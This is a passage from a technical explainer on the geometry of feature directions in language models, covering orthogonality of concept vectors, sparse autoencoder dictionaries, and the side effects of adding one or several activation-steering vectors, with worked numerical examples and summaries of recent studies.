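| Original | Independent 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | Independent 70% samples | About −0.2 |

With all the words, shuffling makes no difference, as the critics would expect. With separate samples, only the original vectors stay orthogonal. Park concludes that the orthogonality reflects meaning as well as set inclusion.

The cosine is −0.2 in the shuffled case because 30% of the child's words are missing from the parent's sample, and these words are unrelated to the parent's vector. If concept vectors are averages of perpendicular word vectors, the expected cosine is −0.3/√(r − 0.4), where r is the number of parent words divided by the number of child words. This gives −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3. With the original vectors, the cosine stays near 0 because the missing words also point partly along the parent's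 vector. So the control confirms what the earlier test on held-out words had already established, that animal words share a component, including animal words that the researchers did not use to estimate it.

The right angle between a parent concept's vector and the differences that lead to its children adds little to this. If each concept's vector is an average over its words and the children divide up the parent's words, the parent's vector is the weighted average of the children's vectors. The differences between the children's vectors and the parent's must then have a weighted average of zero, and so must the inner products of those differences with the parent's vector. This leaves only the small spread of the inner products around zero to explain.

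Shuffling had a much clearer effect on siblings. The vectors for concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" have a substantial cosine in the trained model, and it falls to about 0 after shuffling. In the online exchange, the critics had suggested that another pair of siblings, joy and sadness, come out orthogonal under this method, although opposites should point in opposite directions. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. For random directions in 2,048 dimensions, that would be about ten standard deviations from zero. The positive sign fits the hierarchical picture, in which both vectors share a part for "emotion".

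*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the causal inner product to pairs of concepts and treats values near zero as approximate separability and larger values as a remaining association. Inferring association from a large value is much safer than inferring separability from a value near zero, because two concepts with random directions would also score near zero.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy more simply, by how often words appear near each other in text. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from these co-occurrences, the strongest principal components separate the broad branches of a WordNet tree, and weaker ones separate finer branches. Language models have the same pattern. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal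 concept directions.

All these results concern the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues note that their whitening method works only for the final layer, and that it is an open question how to measure angles in earlier layers.

### When overlap helps

In the toy networks discussed earlier, features occurred independently, and overlap between their directions hurt performance. Real features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can benefit from these correlations by giving overlapping directions to features that occur together.

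Two features that are always both present or both absent can both be read perfectly even when their directions are identical, with a cosine of 1. If a network with one dimension represents each feature with the vector 1/√2, the activation is (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Reading feature 1 with the same vector gives (z₁ + z₂)/2, which equals z₁ because z₁ = z₂. Half of this read-out comes from feature 1, and half is interference from feature 2.

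Prieto and colleagues generalise this example. If all the variation in the features fits into d principal components, a linear network with d dimensions can reconstruct every feature exactly. After centring, the interference in the read-out of feature i equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)zᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's vector and zᵢ is its centred value. This is the part of the signal that would otherwise be missing when wᵢ is shorter than 1.

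The linear arrangement also needs smaller weights. If a network stores m features at full length and filters out the interference with a ReLU, the squared lengths of its vectors add up to about m. In the linear arrangement they add up to d, which is much less when features far outnumber the d dimensions. Weight decay, which is usually used in training language models, therefore favours overlap between correlated features.

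To test realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a dataset from Wikipedia text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the toy ReLU network to compress and reconstruct these inputs. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay strengthened them again.

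The word "Beatles" shows how the network uses the overlap. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly restored it. In real passages, the network's output explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words supplied the missing signal. The other words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When those words occurred without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU usually kept the network from outputting it.

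Whether a word benefits in this way depends on its frequency. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, where recovering a word means explaining at least half of its variance. Another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder.

These results show that small overlaps between co-occurring features can add up without causing the large error feared earlier. If the overlaps match the correlations in the data, their sum moves the read-out towards the right answer. The risk is then in unusual inputs, where a feature appears without the features that usually accompany it, or those features appear without it. Prieto and colleagues' network is far simpler than a transformer, so it shows that training can produce helpful overlap, but not how much of the overlap in language models is helpful.

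### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts have no single direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the months and the days of the week in circles. Prieto and colleagues' network also produced a circle of months. January appears in more passages with December and February than with August, and the months already form a circle when plotted on the two strongest principal components of these correlations. "Christmas" lies near "December". When both words occur, "December" adds to the read-out of "Christmas", but when all twelve months occur, their contributions almost cancel.

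On an evenly spaced circle, neighbouring months are 30° apart and have a cosine of 0.87. Months three places apart are perpendicular, and months six places apart are opposite. A linear decoder recovered the months with 98% of their variance explained, although no two were orthogonal in the full space. Treating them as twelve separate features would therefore overstate the interference. The circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months became nearly orthogonal, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept an ordered arrangement.

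A circle or a map can also arise without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. Two linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities held out of the probes' training, explaining 98% of the variance. Keeping only the two coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those two reduced it to 22%. In this network the features are the two coordinates, and the vectors for Seattle and Denver are points in the plane those coordinates span. The angle between two city vectors therefore reflects the map and doesn't measure interference between separate "Seattle" and "Denver" features.

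### The dictionaries of sparse autoencoders

The best evidence about feature directions in the middle layers of real language models comes from sparse autoencoders. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) compared the angles between dictionary directions with how often the features are active together. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and counted how often features were active in the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. They sorted the features into groups from these counts alone, and one group was active mostly on code and mathematics.

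Features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues grouped the features a second time, by cosine similarity, and the agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above that for randomly reassigned labels. A classifier could also predict a feature's group from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These results rule out chance, but they don't measure how large the overlaps are, because with 16,000 features even a weak tendency would be easy to detect.

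The spread of the directions gives a better idea of how large the cosines between them are. For random directions, the variance would be almost equal in all dimensions. Li and colleagues found that in layer 12 it falls off roughly as k^(−0.47), where k is the rank of the principal component. The decline is gentler near the beginning and end of the network, with exponents of about −0.25. They fitted only the 100 largest components, but if the same rule held for all 2,304 dimensions of the model, the effective dimension in layer 12 would be about 1,200, and the typical cosine would be 0.029 instead of the 0.021 expected for random directions.

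A typical pair of dictionary directions would then still be within 2° of perpendicular. This agrees with Borobia and colleagues, who always found more interference in trained dictionaries than among random directions, but at most about 20% more than the theoretical minimum. The dictionary can therefore be nearly orthogonal on average even if groups of related features overlap strongly.

Unrelated features can overlap too. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that some pairs of dictionary features with different meanings interfere strongly, and that such pairs recur in models with different architectures and training. If models placed unrelated features at random, each would have different overlaps, so the shared pairs probably come from something the models have in common, such as patterns in their training text. Some of the pairs may be related in ways that people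 don't notice. The paper found that the models usually failed to identify the connection when asked.

The autoencoder's training also affects the angles. It minimises the error in rebuilding the activation plus a penalty on the number of dictionary entries in use. Suppose a model represents every mammal as a + m and every bird as a + b, where a stands for "animal" and all three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary containing a, m and b would need two entries for each animal, while one containing a + m and a + b would need only one. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its two entries are 60° apart.

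Park and colleagues also warn that separate entries for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would overlap strongly and be hard to disentangle. They suggest looking instead for the parent concept and the differences between it and its children. A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several specific ones, which are likely to have similar directions. The angles in a dictionary therefore depend on its size and penalty as well as on the model, and comparing them with random directions does not remove the effects of size and penalty.

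### What a right angle between two learned directions means

Perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other when read with inner products, but *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that the concepts they stand for may still be logically related, occur together in the data or influence each other inside the model. The paper also notes that a fitted direction depends on the layer, the data, the centring, the inner product and the extraction method.

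Two probes for truth can be perpendicular even when the model represents truth along a single direction. Suppose researchers train one probe to separate true from false statements about arithmetic and another to do the same for geography, and the model represents "true" along a = (1, 1) in both subjects. If unrelated properties vary along the second axis in the arithmetic statements, the best probe there is (1, 0), which gives that axis no weight. If they vary along the first axis in the geography statements, the best probe there is (0, 1). The arithmetic probe would also do badly on geography, because it uses only the first axis, where the unrelated properties vary. So neither perpendicular probes nor poor transfer between subjects would prove that the model represents truth separately in each subject.

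The difference between the average activations for true and false statements estimates the representation vector instead, and here it would be (1, 1) for both subjects. But in high dimensions such estimates can be perpendicular just because they are noisy. Let the true difference have length 2 in 4,096 dimensions, and let each coordinate of an activation have random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers average n true and n false statements, the squared length of the noise in their estimate is about 2 × 4,096/n. Two independent estimates of the same direction then have an expected cosine of about

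4 / (4 + 8,192/n).

This cosine is 0.05 for n = 100, an angle of 87°, and 0.83 for n = 10,000. A test on new statements would reveal the problem, because a direction estimated from 100 statements of each kind would classify only about 59% of the new ones correctly, compared with 84% for the true direction.

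## What does adding directions do to the other features?

Adding a vector to an activation changes most other features' read-outs very little and a few of them a lot. The size of each change depends on the angle between the added vector and the feature's probe vector. The rescaling that most transformers apply before each layer then shrinks all of these read-outs slightly, even for features at exact right angles to the added vector.

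### How far each read-out moves

Adding αv to an activation changes the read-out of feature j by α⟨b_j, v⟩, where b_j is the feature's probe vector. This change is the same for every input. If v and b_j both have length 1, it equals α times their cosine similarity.

Suppose the activation has 4,096 dimensions and a length of 100, and α is 33, about a third of that length. Steering changes a probe's reading, meaning its inner product with the activation, by 33 if the probe points along v. A probe in a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/64 with v, so its reading changes by about 0.5. Everything else in the text already gives that probe a reading of about 100/64, or 1.56. Steering raises this background to √(1.56² + 0.52²) = 1.64, an increase of 5%. Among a million random probes, the largest change is only about 2.7. But the reading of a probe with a cosine of 0.3 with v changes by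 10, about six times the background.

Disturbance and background are both proportional to 1/√d, so their ratio is always α divided by the activation's length, however wide the model is. But a wider model does reduce the disturbance relative to a feature that is present with a fixed strength. If that strength is 10, a typical disturbance is 5% of it in 4,096 dimensions and 2.5% in 16,384.

These cosines are between the steering vector and the probe vectors, not between representation vectors. In the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, adding the representation vector for "happy", (0.6, 0.8), leaves the "cat" read-out unchanged. Someone who had trained a classifier for "happy" might instead add its probe vector, (0, 1.25), which would raise the "happy" read-out by 1.56 and lower the "cat" read-out by 0.94.

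If we know the probe for a feature that must not change, we can subtract from v its component along that probe. The feature's read-out at that layer then doesn't depend on α, apart from rescaling. If the cosine between v and the probe is 0.3, the subtraction removes 9% of v's squared length. It protects only that feature, and nobody has a probe for every feature a model uses.

### The effect of rescaling

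Before a layer reads the residual stream, most transformers divide the activation by its length and multiply each coordinate by a fixed weight. If v is perpendicular to x, the length of x + αv is √(|x|² + α²). Everything that was already in the activation therefore shrinks by a factor of

1 / √(1 + (α/|x|)²).

| Added length ÷ activation's length | New length ÷ old length | Fall in read-outs perpendicular to v |
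|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 68% |
| 10 | 10.05 | 90% |

A fall like this matters most when a neuron has a threshold. In Sanderson and Sun's Michael Jordan example, the neuron adds the two read-outs and subtracts 1, so a 5% fall in both reduces its output from 1 to 0.9, and a 29% fall reduces it to 0.41.

The fall in the read-outs also depends on the angle between v and x. With α = 33, a cosine of 0.2 raises the length from 100 to 111 and the read-outs fall by 10%, while a cosine of −0.2 lowers the length to 99 and the read-outs grow slightly. In a model whose activations share a large mean, a steering vector that points partly along this mean will lengthen nearly all of them.

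### Side effects of Activation Addition

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced a method called Activation Addition and tested it for side effects. They made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a blank from those for the word "weddings". They then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings. Adding the vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding-related sentences and by 0.994 on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead multiplied perplexity by 0.890 and 1.132, so it improved predictions almost as much on wedding-related sentences but made them worse on the others.

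Another test used about 30,000 statements from ConceptNet, a collection of general knowledge. For example, the model should complete "A salad spinner is used to remove" with "water". Adding the wedding vector hardly changed how often the right word was among the model's top guesses.

Both results are weaker evidence about interference than they seem. The team added the vector only at the start of each text and excluded predictions at the positions it changed. The remaining tokens kept their original activations at that layer, so the vector could affect them only through attention. Testing for interference within a single activation would require examining the altered positions.

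Most of the words whose probability rose furthest had to do with weddings, and "bride" became about five times as likely. But the tokens "OG" and "08" also became at least twice as likely, which is one possible sign of interference. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the model stores these two tokens in superposition with wedding-related tokens. The increase would be hard to notice in practice, since their typical probabilities had been about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 47,000.

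Some of the vectors were very large. To steer towards anger, the team used the difference between "Anger" and "Calm", multiplied by 10. This vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Rescaling would have shrunk everything else in those activations by about 90%, yet the model still wrote fluent text. The fluency is less surprising because the team added the vector at only two tokens of the prompt.

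Turner and colleagues also compared the anger vector with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors changed the model's next-token probabilities more, which the team took as a sign that the anger vector is better targeted. Because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost every feature direction, this result also shows that a vector can be nearly orthogonal to the features and still affect the model's output. Random vectors may have a larger effect because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector pushes them in directions where they usually vary little.

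In other experiments, steering clearly made the text worse. The team used a vector for love minus hate to make LLaMA-3-8B continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. The share of positive continuations rose from 42% to 67%, but the text's perplexity, measured by another model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2, and the continuations became less relevant to the reviews.

### Spillover in proportion to the cosine

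The most direct evidence that angles predict side effects comes from Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They built a direction for each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between the activations for the two words in each of ten antonym pairs. A survey of 1,750 Americans provided ratings of 360 words on the same scales.

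They then asked a model questions such as whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or with "hard". As the model processed the question, they added one of the other 31 directions, such as beautiful–ugly, to the activations of the word "piano". The added vector was 0.33 times as long as the activation, as in the example above. They did not add the vector at the final token, where the model produces its answer, so any effect had to come from the altered representation of the word.

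The average change in the answers was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two directions. This held for Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters and for Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion. In the smaller Qwen model, many answers seemed not to change because their probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the change in log-odds instead, they found the same pattern.

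The overlaps in this study were far larger than chance would produce. If the 32 directions were perpendicular, their three strongest principal components would account for 9% of the variance. Instead, they accounted for more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one. If all directions are weighted equally, shares that large require root-mean-square cosines between pairs of directions of at least about 0.22 and 0.15, respectively. Random directions in these models would have root-mean-square cosines of 0.018 and 0.011.

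Spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but steering along a scale also had a roughly ten times smaller effect on answers about that same scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general. The weaker spillover alone does not show that the model's features are more independent. The ratio of the off-target effect to the on-target effect is a better measure of independence, because in the simple account it equals the cosine.

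These results fit the simple account, but they don't prove that overlap at the steered layer causes the spillover. Later layers might instead raise softness in response to beauty, following the association people make between the two. This would produce the same pattern even without overlap, because the cosines between the directions closely match the correlations between people's ratings. Separating the two explanations would require scales that people associate but whose directions are perpendicular, or scales that people don't associate but whose directions overlap.

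In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) had found the same relationship in token embeddings. They used 28 scales and 301 words, mainly in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. To steer along a scale, they moved each word's embedding by 0.35 times its length, then rescaled it to its original length. Many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, steering along one scale changed the answers on the other by an average of 10 percentage points.

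One remedy is to make the directions perpendicular by whitening the space, as Park and colleagues do with their causal inner product. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces off-target effects, but in their tests it also lowered the correlation between the model's directions and human ratings by about 20%. Some of the overlap is evidently part of what the words mean. If people think of kind things as soft, removing all softness from a "kind" direction slightly changes the concept it represents.

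Some overlap between directions comes from the examples used to build them. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which examines emotion directions in a model that processes speech, estimated that about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from using recordings of the same speakers for both. To remove this effect, the study built each emotion's direction twice, from separate groups of speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60. "Sad" was much more distinct: its two directions had a cosine 0.58 higher than the cosine between "sad" and any other emotion. Steering produced the intended emotion only where this margin was large.

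### Angle and length

Adding a vector turns an activation towards a concept and also changes its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate these effects in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Classifiers recognised the concepts about as well from activations rescaled to length 1 as from the originals, but did little better than chance when given only the length. Nearly all the information about these concepts is therefore in the activation's direction.

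The length of the activations still affected how well the steered models worked. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two ways of turning every activation until it had a chosen cosine γ with the concept direction. One adds enough of the concept vector to reach γ, which also makes the activation longer. The other turns the activation by the same angle but keeps its length fixed. When γ was high, keeping the length fixed led to much higher perplexity and lower scores on a test of general knowledge.

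Aparin and Gaintseva then kept γ at 0.7 and multiplied the activation's length by a factor β. Raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the target behaviour changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept.

A more specific explanation is that turning an activation at a fixed length shrinks its other content relative to what later layers add to the residual stream. If the activation starts out perpendicular to the concept, turning it to γ = 0.7 shrinks everything perpendicular to the concept to √(1 − 0.49), or 0.71, of its previous size. The next layer rescales the activation before using it, so the length doesn't affect that layer's input. But each later layer adds an output whose size doesn't depend on the length of the stream, so the shrunken content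 makes up a smaller part of the running sum. Addition leaves this content at full size, and turning would need β = 1/0.71 = 1.4 to do the same. Aparin and Gaintseva tested nothing above 1.2, so the best value of β could be higher.

This explanation does not fit all their results. When they added the same amount of the vector to every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. They conclude that the outcome also depends on how a method distributes the change among tokens. Adding a fixed amount turns short activations much further than long ones, while using a fixed γ gives every activation the same final angle to the concept.

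### Which concepts can be steered?

A vector that only roughly matches its concept needs more strength to work, and the extra strength also affects the other features. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for signs that a steering vector will work. They built vectors from 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, in six models. For each vector, they measured steerability, or how fast the model's preference for the desired answer grows with the vector's strength.

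The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations used to build it. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 across models and datasets. The average cosine between the steering vector and the activation differences for individual pairs of answers, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also uses, did nearly as well.

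To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from features with known directions. In these activations, the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked the cosine between the estimated and true directions (rank correlation 0.91) but was unrelated to the largest overlap between any two features (correlation −0.01). The ratio in this setting therefore indicates how accurately the vector matches its feature, but it can't be used to tell how close to perpendicular the features are.

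An inaccurate vector also causes more interference. In the earlier example of true and false statements, a vector estimated from 100 statements of each kind has a cosine of about 0.22 with the true direction. To move the feature by 33 in an activation of length 100, we would have to add a vector of length 33/0.22, or about 150. This would move a typical unrelated probe by 2.4, instead of the 0.5 expected with an accurate vector. Rescaling would then shrink everything perpendicular to the added vector by about 45%.

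With 10,000 statements of each kind, the cosine is 0.91, a length of 36 is enough, and the fall is only 6%. The poor estimate would cause extra interference even if every pair of features were exactly perpendicular.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers and did not measure whether steering made the models less fluent. Their results therefore show which vectors change the target behaviour, but not whether those vectors also change other behaviour.

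### Adding several vectors at once

People often want to steer several properties together, such as truthfulness and tone. The change in the read-out of feature j is then the sum of the changes from each vector:

α₁⟨b_j, v₁⟩ + α₂⟨b_j, v₂⟩ + … + α_n⟨b_j, v_n⟩.

The length of the total depends on the angles between the vectors. If n vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of c, their sum has length

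√(n + n(n − 1)c).

The sum of n unit vectors has length √n if they are perpendicular and n if they all point the same way. For three vectors, the length is 1.73 if they are perpendicular, 2.79 if their pairwise cosine is 0.8, and 3 if they are identical. If each vector is added with strength 33 to an activation of length 100, rescaling reduces everything perpendicular to the sum by 13% for perpendicular vectors, 26% for a pairwise cosine of 0.8, and 29% for identical vectors.

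Adding a vector at several layers has a similar effect. The residual stream keeps anything added at earlier layers unless a later layer removes it, so adding the same vector at ten layers can produce a total ten times as long.

A steering method may also combine many directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for each concept. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that two concepts can interfere even if they share no dictionary entries, because the subspaces their entries span are generally not perpendicular. The largest overlap between combinations is greater than the overlap between single entries. With 20 random directions for each concept in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between a combination from one set and a combination from the other is about 2√20/64, or 0.14, while the typical cosine between two single directions is 0.016.

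### Do overlapping vectors weaken each other?

*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) reports a severe failure from adding three vectors together. The study has a single author and few prompts, and most of its measurements come from one model, Qwen3.5-4B. The vectors represented empathy, accountability and minimalism in writing. Deng computed each by subtracting the average activation over a neutral prompt from the average over a statement of the desired attitude. Their pairwise cosines were between 0.74 and 0.87.

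Deng added the directions at 12 consecutive layers. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, normally 15, rose to 22 at a strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1 and about 80,000 at 0.3. With plain addition, the model solved 2 of 50 GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 46 without steering.

Deng attributes the collapse to two separate causes. The first is that the activations become too long, and the measurements support this. At a strength of 0.5, they reached up to 3.4 times their normal length, enough for rescaling to shrink everything perpendicular to the added vectors by about 70%. If the added part is perpendicular to the normal activation, its length grew from about 4 after the first of the 12 layers to 36 after the ninth. This nearly ninefold growth is consistent with additions that point the same way at every layer. If they were perpendicular to each other, the length would have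 reached only about 12.

The second proposed cause is that vectors that are not perpendicular "mutually dampen" each other. Deng measured the cosine between the model's final activation and each of the three vectors. It was 0.64 to 0.66 with only that vector added, and 0.38 to 0.43 with all three added.

When unit vectors all overlap equally, their sum is closer in direction to each of them than it would be if they were perpendicular. For example, if three unit vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.8, the inner product of their sum with any one of them is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The sum has length 2.79, so its cosine with each vector is 2.6/2.79 = 0.93. For three perpendicular unit vectors, that cosine would be only 0.58.

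We can also predict the cosine with the activation. If one vector alone gives 0.65, and the activation was perpendicular to it beforehand, adding all three, each at the same strength, should raise the cosine to about 0.86. Dividing that strength among the three should give about 0.58. Deng measured only 0.38 to 0.43. The later layers probably lowered the cosine by changing these distorted activations, since Deng measured it 11 layers after the last addition and at a strength where perplexity exceeded 120,000.

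Adding the three vectors does make what is distinct about each less prominent. Their pairwise cosines are 0.8, so each vector consists of a shared part with 80% of its squared length and an individual part with 20%. The shared parts point the same way, so their lengths add in full, while the individual parts are perpendicular to one another, so their sum is shorter. The shared part therefore makes up 92% of the sum's squared length, and the sum is mostly what empathy, accountability and minimalism have in common.

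That common part may have little to do with the three concepts. Deng subtracted the activations for the same neutral prompt every time. This alone would give the vectors a cosine of about 0.5 if the activations for all the prompts varied independently and equally around their mean. The three statements are also written in a similar abstract style. So a cosine of 0.8 between two such vectors is weak evidence that the model represents the concepts in similar directions.

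Deng's method, GEMS, avoids the collapse by restricting how the three vectors are added. It changes only the output of each attention layer, before it joins the residual stream. GEMS first makes the vectors perpendicular to this output and to one another. It then mixes them in with small weights, preserves the output's length, and applies the strongest change in the middle layers. Deng tested the effect of removing each of these steps.

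| Condition | GSM8K problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46 |
| All steps of GEMS | 49 |
| Vectors left overlapping | 46 |
| Equal strength at every layer | 48 |
| Change applied to the whole layer's output | 2 |
| Plain addition | 2 |

Deng acknowledges that making the vectors perpendicular is not what prevents the collapse. Without this step, the model solved as many problems as with no steering, and perplexity rose only from 15.15 to 15.49. The difference between 46 and 49 correct answers is too small to show that steering made the model better at math.

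Keeping the length fixed is not enough either, because the version that changes the whole layer's output does this and still fails. Deng says it fails because it corrupts the factual knowledge stored in the MLPs. Accumulated rotation could also explain the failure. The weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 turn a vector by up to about 9° per layer. Applied to the whole output at 12 layers, these turns could add up to nearly 60°. In GEMS itself, they affect only what attention adds to the stream.

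Making the vectors perpendicular helped keep their effects separate. Deng measured how much of the change in later layers lay along each of three perpendicular axes built from the vectors. When the vectors had been made perpendicular, the proportions were roughly 2.4 to 1.4 to 1, close to the intended 3 to 2 to 1. When they had not, the first axis accounted for 60–70% of the total, and the model's text drifted into philosophical jargon.

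Making the vectors perpendicular one after another changes them, and the result depends on the order. If all pairwise cosines are 0.8, the first vector stays the same, while the second keeps only 36% of its squared length and the third 29%, before the method rescales them to length 1. The new third vector has a cosine of 0.54 with the original, so the "minimalism" vector now represents whatever distinguishes minimalism from the other two concepts. Removing the shared part helps if it came from the prompts, but hurts if it was part of the concept.

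### Trained methods

*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) reports that adding steering vectors together often causes interference or makes the text less fluent. Its method, K-Steering, instead trains one non-linear classifier to recognise all the properties from an activation. It then moves the activation along the classifier's gradient, the direction that most increases the scores of the desired properties. This direction depends on the activation, so no single vector v describes the intervention, and the simple formula applies only to one small step at a time.

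MAT-Steer, the method in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025), learns one vector per property and a gate that sets how strongly to apply it to each token. Its training includes an orthogonality term, which favours nearly perpendicular vectors, and a sparsity term, which favours mostly closed gates, so that most tokens are left almost unchanged. On harmless text, which should need little steering, the average gate weight was 0.08. Removing the orthogonality term lowered the method's score from 61.9 to 59.7, and removing the sparsity term lowered it further, to 58.1.

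Simpler methods may do about as well as MAT-Steer. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* tried to replicate the MAT-Steer experiments on truthfulness, toxicity and bias with Llama 3.1 8B. Its parametrised methods, with and without orthogonal vectors, gained about 10 percentage points over no steering. MAT-Steer's published gains are 8.5 to 12 points, but the baselines differ, so the results are only loosely comparable. Without a limit on steering strength, the simpler methods scored worse than ordinary steering with a difference of averages.

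## Can orthogonal directions still affect each other?

Two directions can be exactly perpendicular at one layer and still affect each other later in the network. If a steering vector v is perpendicular to a probe b, adding v doesn't change the read-out along b at that layer, apart from rescaling. But later layers also use the part of the activation that v changed, and their output can change the read-out along b.

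One neuron in two dimensions is enough to show this. Let the activation be (x₁, x₂), and take a neuron like the one in the Michael Jordan example, with the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The layer adds this output to the first coordinate:

new x₁ = x₁ + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), new x₂ = x₂.

| Activation before the layer | Neuron's output | Activation after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
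| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) |

The vector (0, 1) is perpendicular to the first axis, so adding it doesn't change x₁ before the layer. After the layer, x₁ is still unchanged if it started at 0, but the addition raises it to 2 if it started at 1. The effect of adding one direction therefore depends on how much of the other is present, which the angle between them doesn't measure.

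Even without a non-linearity, a layer can map perpendicular inputs to nearly parallel outputs. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1) maps (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 0.1). These outputs are less than 6° apart. In general, the inner product of the outputs Wu and Wv is uᵀWᵀWv, which can differ from uᵀv. W preserves all right angles only if it is a rotation or reflection, up to scale, and the weights of attention layers and MLPs need not have that form. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues defines orthogonality in another way, suited to the final layer.

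Attention also multiplies activations together. Before normalisation, the score between two tokens with activations x and y has the form xᵀMy, where the matrix M combines the query and key weights. If we add v to the first activation and w to the second, the score changes by

vᵀMy + xᵀMw + vᵀMw.

The last term appears only when both vectors are present. It depends on M, so it can be large even when v and w are perpendicular.

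### Eight hundred orthogonal vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in code. The researcher started from MELBO, Mack and Turner's method of searching for a vector of fixed length that changes later activations as much as possible. One vector MELBO found, with length 7, made the model reply with a Python class when added at layer 8.

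The researcher recorded the activations that this vector produced at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of one prompt, then used gradient descent to adjust a new vector until adding it at layer 8 gave nearly the same average at layer 16. After every step, the researcher removed the new vector's components along the original vector and all the vectors already found, so the vectors are orthogonal up to rounding error.

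The model has 2,048 dimensions, and the procedure produced 1,558 vectors before the lengths of the remaining ones fell to zero. Up to about the 700th, the vectors gave next-token probabilities on the prompt very close to those from the original vector. The 129th vector still produced Python and the 893rd produced what looked like JavaScript, but from about the 1,032nd onwards most vectors no longer produced code. The effect also occurred on other prompts.

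The new vectors had lengths of about 20, nearly three times the original's length. When the researcher shortened some of them to length 7, the model went back to its usual reply. The average of the first 20 vectors didn't produce code either, and the average of the first two produced it only sometimes.

An online commenter pointed out that these averages were short, because the average of n orthogonal vectors of length a has length a/√n. For 20 vectors of length 20, this is about 4.5, less than the length at which single vectors had failed. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √n to restore the original length, the model wrote code again. So the plain averages failed because they were too short, but this doesn't explain why so many orthogonal vectors work.

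Another commenter proposed that the model has a single "true" code direction d, and that every vector has its effect through its component along d. Orthogonal vectors can all have a component along d, but the squares of their cosines with d add up to at most 1. If each cosine were 0.3, as the commenter first suggested, there could be at most 11 such vectors, however many dimensions the model had. With 800 orthogonal vectors, the cosines cannot all exceed 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 with that cosine has a component of about 0.7 along d.

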